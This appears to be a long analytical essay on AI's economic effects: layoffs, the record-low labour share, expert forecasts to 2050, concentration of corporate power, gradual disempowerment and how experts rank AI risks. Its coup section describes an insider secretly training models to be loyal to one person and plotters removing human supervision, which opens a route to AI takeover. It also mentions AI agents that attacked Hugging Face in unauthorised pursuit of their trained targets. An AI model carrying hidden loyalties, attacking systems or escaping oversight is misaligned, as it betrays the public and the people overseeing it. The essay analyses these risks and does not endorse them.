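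Employers give a lower figure. They blamed AI for 101,743 of the US job cuts they announced in the first half of 2026, about 23% of the total, according to an opinion article published by ZNetwork. The article suggests the real number could be much higher, because firms may hide AI among other explanations. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, instead calls AI a convenient scapegoat for cuts that firms wanted anyway. He says AI could not do the jobs in question until December 2025.

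Both kinds of report rely on someone's opinion of what caused the job losses, and their figures differ widely. This hardly matters for the mildest claim, because even if employers were honest about only one in ten of the job losses they attributed to AI, about 10,000 people would have lost their jobs to AI in six months. Workers who lose jobs in mass layoffs typically lose more than a year's earnings over the following decades.

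### Employment and pay across the economy

Reducing total employment would take far more than this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that in American businesses outside farming, output grew by 2.6% and total hours worked by 0.2% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation. Hours and pay might both have grown faster without AI.

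Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, reached a similar view in November. He said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far and that AI had added some jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, and he wanted the country to prepare for serious short-term disruption, though he did not predict it.

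Other studies of the whole labour market have also found little effect. The Forecasting Research Institute cites work by Gimbel and colleagues and by Davis. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable, while Davis found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged since late 2022 but wages there had not fallen. If employers needed far fewer people in those sectors, wages would normally come under downward pressure eventually. Wages may not have had time to fall, or firms may be keeping experienced, higher-paid staff.

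A large effect of AI might appear next in productivity, or output per hour. Productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter. In that quarter it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but a single quarter is a poor guide, and the bureau's first estimate for it was 3.6%.

Over a longer period, productivity growth looks healthy but not extraordinary. It has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that the recent gains began before AI could have caused them, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. The average since 2019 supports his argument because it includes three years before ChatGPT existed, but it doesn't show what AI contributed in 2026.

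### The labour share

Critics' most striking statistic is the labour share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. Another official measure counts employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. It fell to 49.6%, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

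Pay can rise even as workers' share of output falls. Over the past year, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation while output per hour rose by 2.4%, so workers became slightly better off but most of the gain went to others. If consumer and business prices rise at the same rate, that gap of 1.7 percentage points lowers a labour share of 53% or 54% by about 0.9 percentage points in a year.

Most of the long decline came before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the bureau's measure reached 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The share has fallen 13.5 points since 1960, and 9 to 12 of those points came by the 2010s. Economists disagree about how much of the decline to blame on weaker bargaining power, automation of all kinds and changes in how businesses record their income, according to IBTimes'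 *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

The latest fall in the share, from 53.7% to 52.7% between the first and third quarters of 2026, is harder to dismiss because it came as AI was spreading through the economy. Over the year to the third quarter, profit per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7%. AI might have helped firms produce more without paying more, but the figures could also be explained by firms gaining more power over prices or wages. The timing alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, so the record low is not yet evidence that AI has harmed workers.

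### What economists expect by 2050

The claim that a large and lasting loss is coming rests on forecasts, because current statistics cannot show whether it is. The most detailed forecasts are in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the source of the earlier figure of 10 million lost jobs. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took about eight hours on average to answer the questions.

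The Forecasting Research Institute contacted 4,866 experts in all, but its sample of economists is small. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more likely to be European than those invited. When the institute weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, the economists' forecasts for the labour force became more pessimistic, but the change was smaller than the forecasts' margin of uncertainty.

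The institute asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for forecasts that took every possibility into account. The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030 at the same cost and reliability as a person. Respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it. These are the economists' median forecasts for 2050:

| Outcome in 2050 | Slow progress | All possibilities | Rapid progress |
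|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. It would fall even with slow AI progress, largely because the population is ageing. The institute treats the difference between slow and rapid progress, 4.2 percentage points, as the effect of AI. That is a little over half of the fall from 62.6% to 55%. There are about 270 million Americans aged 16 or over, so 4.2 percentage points is 11 million people, which the institute rounds to 10 million.

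The figure leaves out people who lose a job and keep looking for another, because they remain in the labour force. With the higher unemployment rate included, about 12 million fewer people would have jobs under rapid progress than under slow progress. The institute adds that the two scenarios may differ in ways other than AI, and that a larger population in 2050 would mean more lost jobs.

The typical economist was very unsure about these numbers. In the rapid-progress scenario, the 80% interval for labour force participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This typical economist therefore saw a one-in-ten chance that participation would be below 45.5%, which would mean at least 37 million fewer people in the labour force than with slow progress. The interval for annual economic growth was also wide, from 1% to 7%.

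The upper end of the forecast, 61% participation, is higher than the 59.2% that economists expect with slow AI progress. If the upper half of the forecast follows a bell curve, the typical economist saw about an 18% chance that participation would stay above 59.2% even if AI advanced very fast. Some of that uncertainty is about ageing and immigration, so 18% is not exactly the chance that AI destroys no jobs overall, but it is hard to reconcile with near-certain mass unemployment.

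Those intervals describe one typical economist's uncertainty. When the Forecasting Research Institute combined all the economists' forecasts, which adds their disagreements with each other, the interval for participation widened to between about 45% and 65%, a range that extends above today's level. The combined forecast also gave about a 14% chance of participation below 45%.

The economists also expected rapid progress to make most households richer. With rapid progress, workers in 2050 would get 45% of a $54.7 trillion economy, or $24.6 trillion. In the all-possibilities forecast, they would get 50% of $43.7 trillion, or $21.9 trillion. Workers' total earnings would therefore be about 13% higher with rapid progress, despite their smaller share, and would be divided among fewer people.

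That total does not show the losses of people who had left the labour force. The AI experts were also more pessimistic than the economists about the effects of rapid progress. They expected unemployment of 8% in 2050 and a labour share of 40%, though they put median household income at $95,000, above its 2023 level of $80,610.

### How recent progress changes the forecast

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 6.7% to 20%. They answered before the mathematical proofs of late 2026, which justify a much higher figure.

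If the rapid-progress scenario has a 14% probability, it contributes about 1.6 million expected job losses by 2050 (0.14 × 11.3 million). Raising the probability to 50% increases that to about 5.7 million. These figures omit any losses from moderate progress, which the economists considered the most likely outcome, at 47%.

Most of the uncertainty would remain even if AI progressed faster. The institute analysed why the economists' forecasts differed and found that they disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Some expected firms to take decades to adopt AI, as they did with electricity, while others expected many people to leave work. Evidence about how firms use the new systems would do more to settle that disagreement than a laboratory breakthrough.

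The forecasts for the labour share already look too cautious. The economists expected it to fall to 54.3% by 2030 in their all-possibilities forecast, and to 52% if progress was rapid. The bureau's figure was already 52.7% by the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough, because the survey started from a 2025 share of 55.48%, which is higher than the bureau's recent figures and may come from a slightly different series. Even so, the comparison suggests that the labour share can fall quickly without the drop in participation that the economists expected to accompany it.

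### Acemoglu, Amodei and Altman

Acemoglu expects much smaller effects. He told Lichtenberg that firms will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, and that AI will raise productivity by about 0.55% in total over ten years. The productivity gain is the share of tasks automated multiplied by the average cost saving on each, so his figures imply an average saving of about 11% on those tasks.

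That is much closer to the $190 tax software than to the $10 software. The machine takes over the work, but the price barely falls and few new customers appear. Five per cent of the work done by 167 million people is equivalent to about 8 million jobs, although firms would spread much of that reduction across workers who keep their jobs. AI could therefore do substantial harm even if its benefits are as small as Acemoglu estimates. He told Lichtenberg that the debate should be about corporate power and the "displacement and unequalizing roles of AI."

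Acemoglu's 5% estimate may be out of date. It rests on a judgement he published in 2024, that most tasks exposed to AI were either of low value or not yet possible to automate reliably. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a benchmark of programming problems on which AI systems went from solving 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Acemoglu repeated the 5% figure in June 2026, and he has some support from studies that found little productivity gain at most companies that adopted AI. But a limit of 5% becomes harder to defend as AI becomes more reliable.

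Amodei gave the best-known warning of severe job losses in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 is 5%, or 6% with rapid AI progress. They also expected white-collar jobs to still make up about a fifth of the workforce in 2050 even with rapid progress, while skilled trades and industrial jobs shrank from 13% to 8%. Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so it is too early to call his warning wrong, but in the summer of 2026 there was no sign of unemployment on that scale among graduates.

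A year later Amodei sounded more hopeful. On stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, in May 2026, he invoked the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something cheaper can increase total demand for it. ZNetwork describes his version as the claim that automating most of a job expands what is left of it. The $10 tax software is an example. The argument depends on strong demand and on people still having something to do, so it is more plausible if AI does 40% of a job than if it does all of it. Amodei could consistently believe that the expansion will come first and the losses later.

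Altman had predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while AI created unprecedented wealth. In 2026, according to ZNetwork, he said that the purpose of AI was not to take people's jobs and called chief executives tone-deaf for saying otherwise. ZNetwork attributes the change of tone to worsening opinion polls. Fairlie and Wu note that Altman also said he had expected more displacement by now than had occurred. Whatever his motives, that admission is consistent with the unemployment figures, but it concerns the timing of job losses and is weak evidence about whether they will come.

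### Doubting AI's powers while predicting mass job loss

Some critics say that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, but also that AI will certainly destroy a vast number of jobs. These claims are in tension, because employers cannot replace most of their workers for long with AI that is unreliable and needs constant supervision. To replace most workers, AI would have to plan, solve unfamiliar problems and act without supervision, and those abilities would also make a catastrophe easier to imagine.

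In the forecasts, economists expected the largest job losses in the rapid-progress scenario. Experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% in that scenario, compared with 1% if progress is slow. A critic who calls mass job loss nearly certain because rapid progress is nearly certain should therefore use the 5% figure, unless they have a separate reason to think that very capable AI will be safe.

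AI could do nearly every job without causing a catastrophe, because it might have no goals of its own or people might keep it under control. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 discussion similarly expected very capable AI but saw little danger of an existential catastrophe this century. This version of the complaint is consistent, but it depends on AI being extremely powerful, so a critic who makes it cannot also dismiss the warnings as hype about a weak technology.

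In an October 2026 paper, *The Humanist Review of AI*, Acemoglu argues that the present direction of AI risks job losses and greater inequality, and that its benefits will be smaller than the industry expects, according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026). Technology companies build tools for automation because they think businesses want them, and businesses plan for automation because nobody offers them anything else. Acemoglu wants governments to help create demand for tools that complement workers, and he wants less discussion of speculative fears about artificial general intelligence.

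This argument assumes only that AI is good enough for managers to choose it over junior staff. It fits the payroll evidence on young workers and the weak evidence of productivity gains from AI, and it doesn't depend on a forecast of mass unemployment. But the harm it describes is more certain because it is smaller. If AI can profitably take over only 5% of tasks, most people will keep their jobs, and a critic who wants to rank economic harms above catastrophe has to rely more on catastrophe being very unlikely.

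## Concentration of economic power as a harm and as a route to catastrophe

Even if nearly everyone keeps working, AI could give a few companies and their owners much more control over markets and governments. Acemoglu wants more debate about that corporate power, and some critics rank it above every other risk from AI. Several researchers think concentrated power could itself lead to catastrophe, in the form of a permanent loss of human control.

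### Four meanings of concentration

"Concentration" can refer to a few firms' share of a market, the share of income that goes to capital, the distribution of household wealth, or political influence. A country can have one without the others. If every citizen owned an equal stake in a monopoly, one firm would control the market but its profits would be shared equally. Wealth could also be extremely concentrated in a competitive market, if ten families owned the thousand firms competing in it.

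AI depends on markets for chips, cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet) and models. Nvidia has sold most of the specialised chips. In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30–40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. At 35% each, Amazon and Microsoft alone would score 2 × 35², or 2,450. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

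The market for models is younger and less settled. *Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, names six main developers: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The last two are start-ups, but Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

The capital share is roughly what remains of income after firms pay their workers. American workers receive 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming. The other 47.3% includes profits, interest and rent, but also taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The split also depends on what counts as pay. The economist Tyler Cowen, interviewing Acemoglu in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), said that the labour share has fallen only from 62% to 60% if it includes the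 company stock that workers receive.

Household wealth indicates who owns capital. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of US households held about two-thirds of household wealth in 2025, while the poorer half held about 2.5%. Economists expect the richest tenth's share to reach 80% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly.

Political influence is the hardest of the four to measure, because there are figures for what companies spend on politics but no comparable figure for what they gain from it. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose steeply, from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but that is still a small sum for such a company. Election spending is larger. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (Schneier and Sanders, July 2026) reports that political groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic spent millions of dollars in a single Democratic primary for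 a seat in Congress. The two sides were opposing each other over AI safety, so the total overstates the industry's ability to get what it wants.

### How AI could concentrate power

One mechanism of concentration is the fixed cost of computing power. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model and $20 a year to serve each customer. With 100 million customers, its average cost is $30. A rival that spends the same on training but has only 10 million customers has an average cost of $120. The larger company can charge $40 and make a profit while the rival goes bankrupt.

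The real sums are much larger. Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders put US companies' spending on data centres in 2026 at three-quarters of a trillion dollars. In a later essay, *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), they argue that much of this cost is a choice, because nothing about the technology forces companies to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale or to run them on every web search. A rival willing to stay a little behind can avoid much of the expense.

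A start-up with a good model also needs data, skilled staff, rented computers and a way to reach customers, and the AI Now Institute argues that the big technology companies control most of these. Its best evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. After a judge ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, the Justice Department asked the court to make the company sell its Chrome browser. OpenAI, the best-known AI start-up, offered to buy Chrome, apparently because it wanted a route to users that it did not have.

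Income can also shift from workers to the owners of capital. Acemoglu said on Conversations with Tyler that automation reduces the labour share, and cited his own work and 20 to 30 papers by other researchers that find this effect within firms or industries. Wages can still rise, partly because of new tasks, which he said make up 40–50% of the work Americans do today. Cowen had pointed to a recent French study that found that automation did not harm the labour share. Acemoglu did not know the study, but accepted that the effects are harder to trace across a whole economy, where workers and sales also move between firms.

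In an example from Schneier and Sanders, an AI assistant for doctors could give each doctor more time with patients, or a practice's managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. If each doctor earns $250,000 and the software costs $200,000, the practice saves $800,000 a year. Patients would get most of that through lower prices if many practices compete, but if one chain owns every practice in town, its shareholders would keep it. If only one company sells the software, it can raise the price until most of the saving goes to its own shareholders. So how much owners gain from automation depends partly on market share.

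Companies can then spend the money on politics. In Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, local officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. Schneier and Sanders report that the developers sued, forced a settlement and went ahead. The case shows that a company can get its way after losing a vote, although wealthy developers were beating small towns in court long before AI.

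### Open models, falling prices and new entrants

The strongest evidence against lasting concentration is the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many large American companies now use these models, many of them Chinese. Cowen told Acemoglu that, by some accounts, open-weight models are only nine months behind the best private ones. He considers the market extraordinarily competitive and thinks users will get the gains, as they did with electricity and antibiotics.

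Falling prices support Cowen's view. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the cost of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Companies with a secure monopoly rarely cut prices so much so quickly. Although Schneier and Sanders worry about concentration, they think demand for huge data centres may fall as people run smaller models on their own phones and computers. They compare the present building boom to the fibre-optic cable bubble of the early 2000s.

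Governments can enter the market too. Switzerland's universities, research funders and supercomputing centres have built a public model called Apertus, using licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower. Schneier and Sanders call it the best example of AI that serves a democratic public interest. Apertus shows that a small country can build a model without a technology giant, but not that the country can match the best models.

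Acemoglu said he goes back and forth on this. He gave about a 30% chance, a number he admitted he was making up, that the profits will go to chip companies or application developers instead of model makers. That would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, but if the profits went to Nvidia, the concentration would only move to another company. Cowen asked why the figure was not 95%. Acemoglu answered that investors value the leading companies as if the winner will take most of the market, and that the US and China compete as if they believed the same. Investors can be wrong, and several companies could each be worth a great deal in a very large market.

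A nine-month lag matters little for writing a letter or checking an invoice, because the older model is good enough. It matters much more for cyberattacks, warfare or AI research, and it matters more the faster AI improves. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every year, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as a model nine months behind. If the length doubles every four months, the ratio is about 4.8. Open weights also don't give people the computers needed to run a hundred thousand copies of a model.

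Cheap AI is good for customers, but it could raise capital's share of income by giving employers more reason to replace people with software that costs almost nothing. This may be why Acemoglu doubts that competition alone is enough. In the abstract of his paper *Harms of AI*, reproduced by The Living Library, he argues that the harm comes from using AI to empower companies and governments against workers and citizens, and that governments may need to redirect research as well as promote competition.

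### The case for putting power first

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* treats concentration of power as the main issue in the AI debate. It argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. It also argues that companies and public agencies mostly use AI on people instead of for them, in hiring, banking, policing and immigration enforcement, where those affected often cannot see how a system judged them or challenge the result. It recommends stronger unions, strict bans on the most harmful uses and the break-up of large firms.

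The report holds that its case stands whether or not AI works well. This is partly right, since a bad hiring system can do a lot of damage if every large employer buys it. But a company whose products do not work will eventually struggle to keep its power, so the report's warning about power is in tension with its 2025 claim that no profitable uses of AI existed or were even on the horizon. The warning has held up better than the claim. The report gave Anthropic's value as $61.5 billion, and by July 2026 Cowen was calling it a trillion-dollar company with rapidly growing revenue.

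Schneier and Sanders call the concentration of power and wealth in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They want governments to tax AI computation, limit money in politics and fund public alternatives. In their August essay, they argue that pausing research or having the government screen new models would not address the social problem, because the law and the market determine what companies do with the technology.

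That argument is persuasive for jobs, energy bills and copyright, but much less so for abilities that are dangerous whoever has them. A model that can break into hospital computers is still dangerous if a public university owns it, and giving it away free would let any criminal with a good enough computer use it. The open models that weaken a monopoly can therefore make this kind of misuse harder to stop. Schneier and Sanders also do not estimate the probability or size of the harm, so their essays show that concentration deserves attention, but not that it deserves more than everything else.

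### Whose objectives, and who decides

In October 2026 Acemoglu posted daily questions about AI on X, and the economist Joshua Gans replied to each, later collecting the discussion in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). It began with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Acemoglu thought they showed "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, meaning that they had pursued the targets they were trained on in ways that nobody had authorised. He also asked which humans people have in mind when they say such systems are out of line with human objectives, since the interests of AI company leaders differ from those of American workers or people in poor countries.

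Gans agreed that this was the right question. A machine-learning system learns by trying to score well on a formula, which a person always chooses. The people who rate a model's answers during training also pass on their own judgement. Gans mentioned the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its models without the kind of public convention that a democracy would hold. He wrote that users usually do not mind these choices, but that sometimes they may not notice a bias.

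Acemoglu and Gans disagreed about what to do. By Gans's account, Acemoglu wants to confine the use of AI to safe areas, much as laboratories confine dangerous germs. Gans objected that this would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few approved organisations. He thought most people would never have used AI if governments had taken that approach from the start. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions". He admitted he was biased, because he has an AI start-up that a very cautious regulator might forbid.

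Acemoglu then turned to democracy. He wrote that people in the industry say AI will transform work, science and politics, but also say experts should decide how, and he found the two claims hard to reconcile. He listed the usual defences of leaving it to experts: politics is too polarised, the subject is too complex for most citizens, competition will keep companies in line, and today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He found many of these unconvincing, answering the point about polarisation, for example, by saying that large decisions sometimes bring a society together.

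Amodei says he agrees about democracy. In November, after a report that many people at Anthropic wanted humanity to hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, he replied that his essays constantly stress the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern it. Lovely (2026) answered in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody had voted for a project to replace human workers, or would if asked. The lack of a vote is not a sufficient objection to a new technology, since nobody voted for the car or the internet either, but it is a stronger objection if voters could not reverse the change later. Gans's preference for fixing problems as they appear also depends on people still having the power to fix them, and some researchers doubt that they will.

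### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose their influence over firms and states without any robot uprising or plot, because these institutions will no longer need them. They say people exert this influence both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and unintentionally, because institutions depend on them. A government that needs educated workers builds schools, and one that needs willing soldiers avoids enraging their families. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

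The nearest existing example is what political scientists call a rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or similar income instead of by taxing its people. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the same could happen in countries without oil. But Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and has kept it, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive.

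Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, "relative disempowerment", people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and elections continue but matter less. In the more severe one, "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Growth figures could look excellent in both cases, and wages could also be misleading. In a simple model inspired by Korinek's work, wages rise for years as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every job.

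The people who gain economic power from AI might not keep it either. A company whose managers check every decision would lose business to one that lets AI decide, so owners and executives would be under pressure to hand over their own power. A few rich people could therefore hold power only for a time before it passes to AI. Kulveit and colleagues differ most on this point from the AI Now Institute, which worries that people at the top will have too much control.

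A common remedy, which Schneier and Sanders support, is for governments to tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if most citizens came to live on such payments, the state would have economic power over them and they would no longer have any over the state. They call this shifting the burden from one institution to another. Citizens would still need support, but it matters whether they receive a payment that a government can stop or own shares that it can't easily take away.

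Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows things down, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, and also that the expectation of powerful AI could cause great upheaval before the technology arrives.

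He is right that a future without resistance is implausible. Opposition to data centres already crosses party lines in the US. But resistance can fail, as it did in Saline. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it might fail because companies can use their wealth to influence the governments and media that would have to restrain them. Timing also matters, because a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. Workers who wait to organise until AI has taken most jobs would already have lost their main source of leverage.

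### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a more general account of how ordinary harms could add up. It distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe this way, as a single decisive moment rather than any combination of events that is bad overall. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

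Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, and household devices are easy to hack. Then a cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived cuts the electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too overwhelmed by crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

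In Kasirzadeh's scenario society collapses, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a society that might run very smoothly without responding to what people want. Economic concentration contributes to both outcomes, but in Kasirzadeh's scenario it is only one of several weaknesses.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly. But a catastrophe has to be permanent to count as existential, and Covid doesn't show that the damage would be, since trade and travel recovered within a few years.

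### AI-enabled coups

A small group could also take power on purpose. "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 paper, starts from the fact that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to fire, officials to sign orders and engineers to keep the electricity running. Any of these people can refuse, and AI that could do their jobs would remove that check.

The researchers described several ways it might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to that person, and the loyalty could spread unnoticed as governments and armies adopted the models. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, in which case they might not need an official position.

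Making AI do what its operators want does not protect against a coup, because a perfectly obedient system is a better tool for the plotters than an unreliable one. A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI with weapons and secrets while cutting out most of the people who could supervise it, which would make it easier for a system with other goals to take over from them.

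Concentration makes such a coup easier because there are fewer people to persuade, corrupt or replace. Someone who misused one company's model would face nine rivals if ten companies had equally good models, but if one company was far ahead, its own staff might be the only obstacle.

### From market power to lost control

Put together, these arguments give a possible route from ordinary market concentration to a permanent loss of popular control.

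| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A few firms control most of the chips and cloud computing that advanced AI needs | Documented |
| Firms replace workers with AI, and owners receive more of the income | The labour share is at a record low, but AI's part in that is unproven |
| AI companies spend their money on politics | The spending is documented, but its overall effect on laws is not |
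| Governments depend on AI profits more than on taxes from workers | Conjecture, by analogy with oil states |
| AI replaces most officials, police and soldiers | Conjecture |
| Voting, striking and protesting no longer change anything | Conjecture |

The steps in the first three rows can all be reversed. Governments have broken up monopolies before, and a new law can tax profits or limit campaign spending. The route leads to catastrophe only if the last three steps follow, and nobody has observed those in any country. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar route as a flowchart, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to survive. The flowchart shows what would have to happen, but it isn't evidence that any of it is likely.

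Small disagreements about each step produce large disagreements about the result. Someone who gives each of the last three steps a 50% chance, once the step before it has happened, gets 0.5³, or 12.5%, for all three. At 20% each, the result is 0.8%. No evidence yet shows which estimate is closer, so the claim that this route is nearly certain is no better supported than the claim that extinction is nearly certain.

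To find out sooner, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of national income that AI systems generate, separately from labour and other capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The share of government revenue that comes from AI companies would also be useful. If it stayed low while labour's share of income fell, the comparison with oil states would look weaker.

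### Whether "existential" is the right word

A sceptic could reply that this is ordinary politics described in frightening terms. Rich companies have bought influence for centuries, and societies have sometimes taken it back. If every unfair distribution of power counted as an existential risk, the term would be too broad to distinguish human extinction from a bad election result.

The objection holds for Schneier and Sanders's use of "existential." They describe companies that corrupt politics, and they want public campaign financing and state regulation to restrain those companies. A threat that voters can still remove by such means is serious but not permanent, so it is not existential in the usual sense.

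The loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe meets that definition because nobody could reverse it. They point out that past tyrannies still needed human workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. An AI-run state might not have that weakness. It is less clear whether a permanent dictatorship by a few people would count, since some humans would still be in charge. Most people would probably say that humanity had lost control of its future if ten people held all of that control, but the definition does not settle the matter, and survey respondents who interpret it differently may give different answers about "existential risk".

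A critic who wants to discuss concentrated economic power instead of catastrophe has to decide whether the concentration is reversible. If it is, it is an alternative to catastrophic risk, and the critic has to compare its harms with a small chance of mass death by size as well as likelihood. If it is irreversible, it can be as grave as other existential risks, but the critic's argument then relies on steps as speculative as those in warnings about extinction.

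### Safety rules that protect large firms

Measures against catastrophe could make concentration worse. Suppose a law requires every developer of advanced AI to spend $50 million a year on testing, security and paperwork. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $100 million. The law might prevent accidents, but it would also protect the largest companies from competitors, even if legislators did not intend this.

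Schneier and Sanders think that heavier regulation suits Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful company. Gans's worry about walls is similar. Kasirzadeh suggests dividing oversight in a way that might help. Central control, like that over nuclear weapons, would cover the development of the most advanced systems, while a network of specialised regulators would watch how smaller harms build up elsewhere. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, or apply the strictest rules only above a certain amount of computing power, so that a start-up pays for expensive tests only when it trains a model comparable to those of the leading companies.

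Exemptions do not fully remove the conflict. A government that wants to keep a model capable of designing a virus away from criminals has to limit who can use it, which gives the permitted users a capability that nobody else has. The coup research treats this exclusive access as a danger in itself. Outside auditors, access for more than one branch of government, and legal protection for staff who report abuses could reduce the danger without making the model public. But someone would still have to choose the auditors, and a government planning to misuse the model could not be trusted to do so.

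## How experts rank AI risks against one another

Most surveys on AI cover a single danger, so they can't show whether experts worry more about what AI could do or about who will own it. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked a panel of 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI, covering both concerns, and published the results in June 2026. On a five-point scale of expected severity, dangerous AI capabilities scored 3.49 and the centralisation of power scored 3.47. The closeness of these scores suggests that experts on AI risk care about more than doomsday. But the scores are hard to compare because the top of the scale includes both a loss of $100 billion and the end of humanity.

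### Where the 24 risks come from

The list comes from a public database. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched more than 17,000 articles, took recommendations from experts, and found 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. From these they extracted 1,725 risks. They wanted a shared vocabulary because writers often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

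They sorted the risks into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxic content
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious use
- human-computer interaction, such as relying on AI too much
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems themselves

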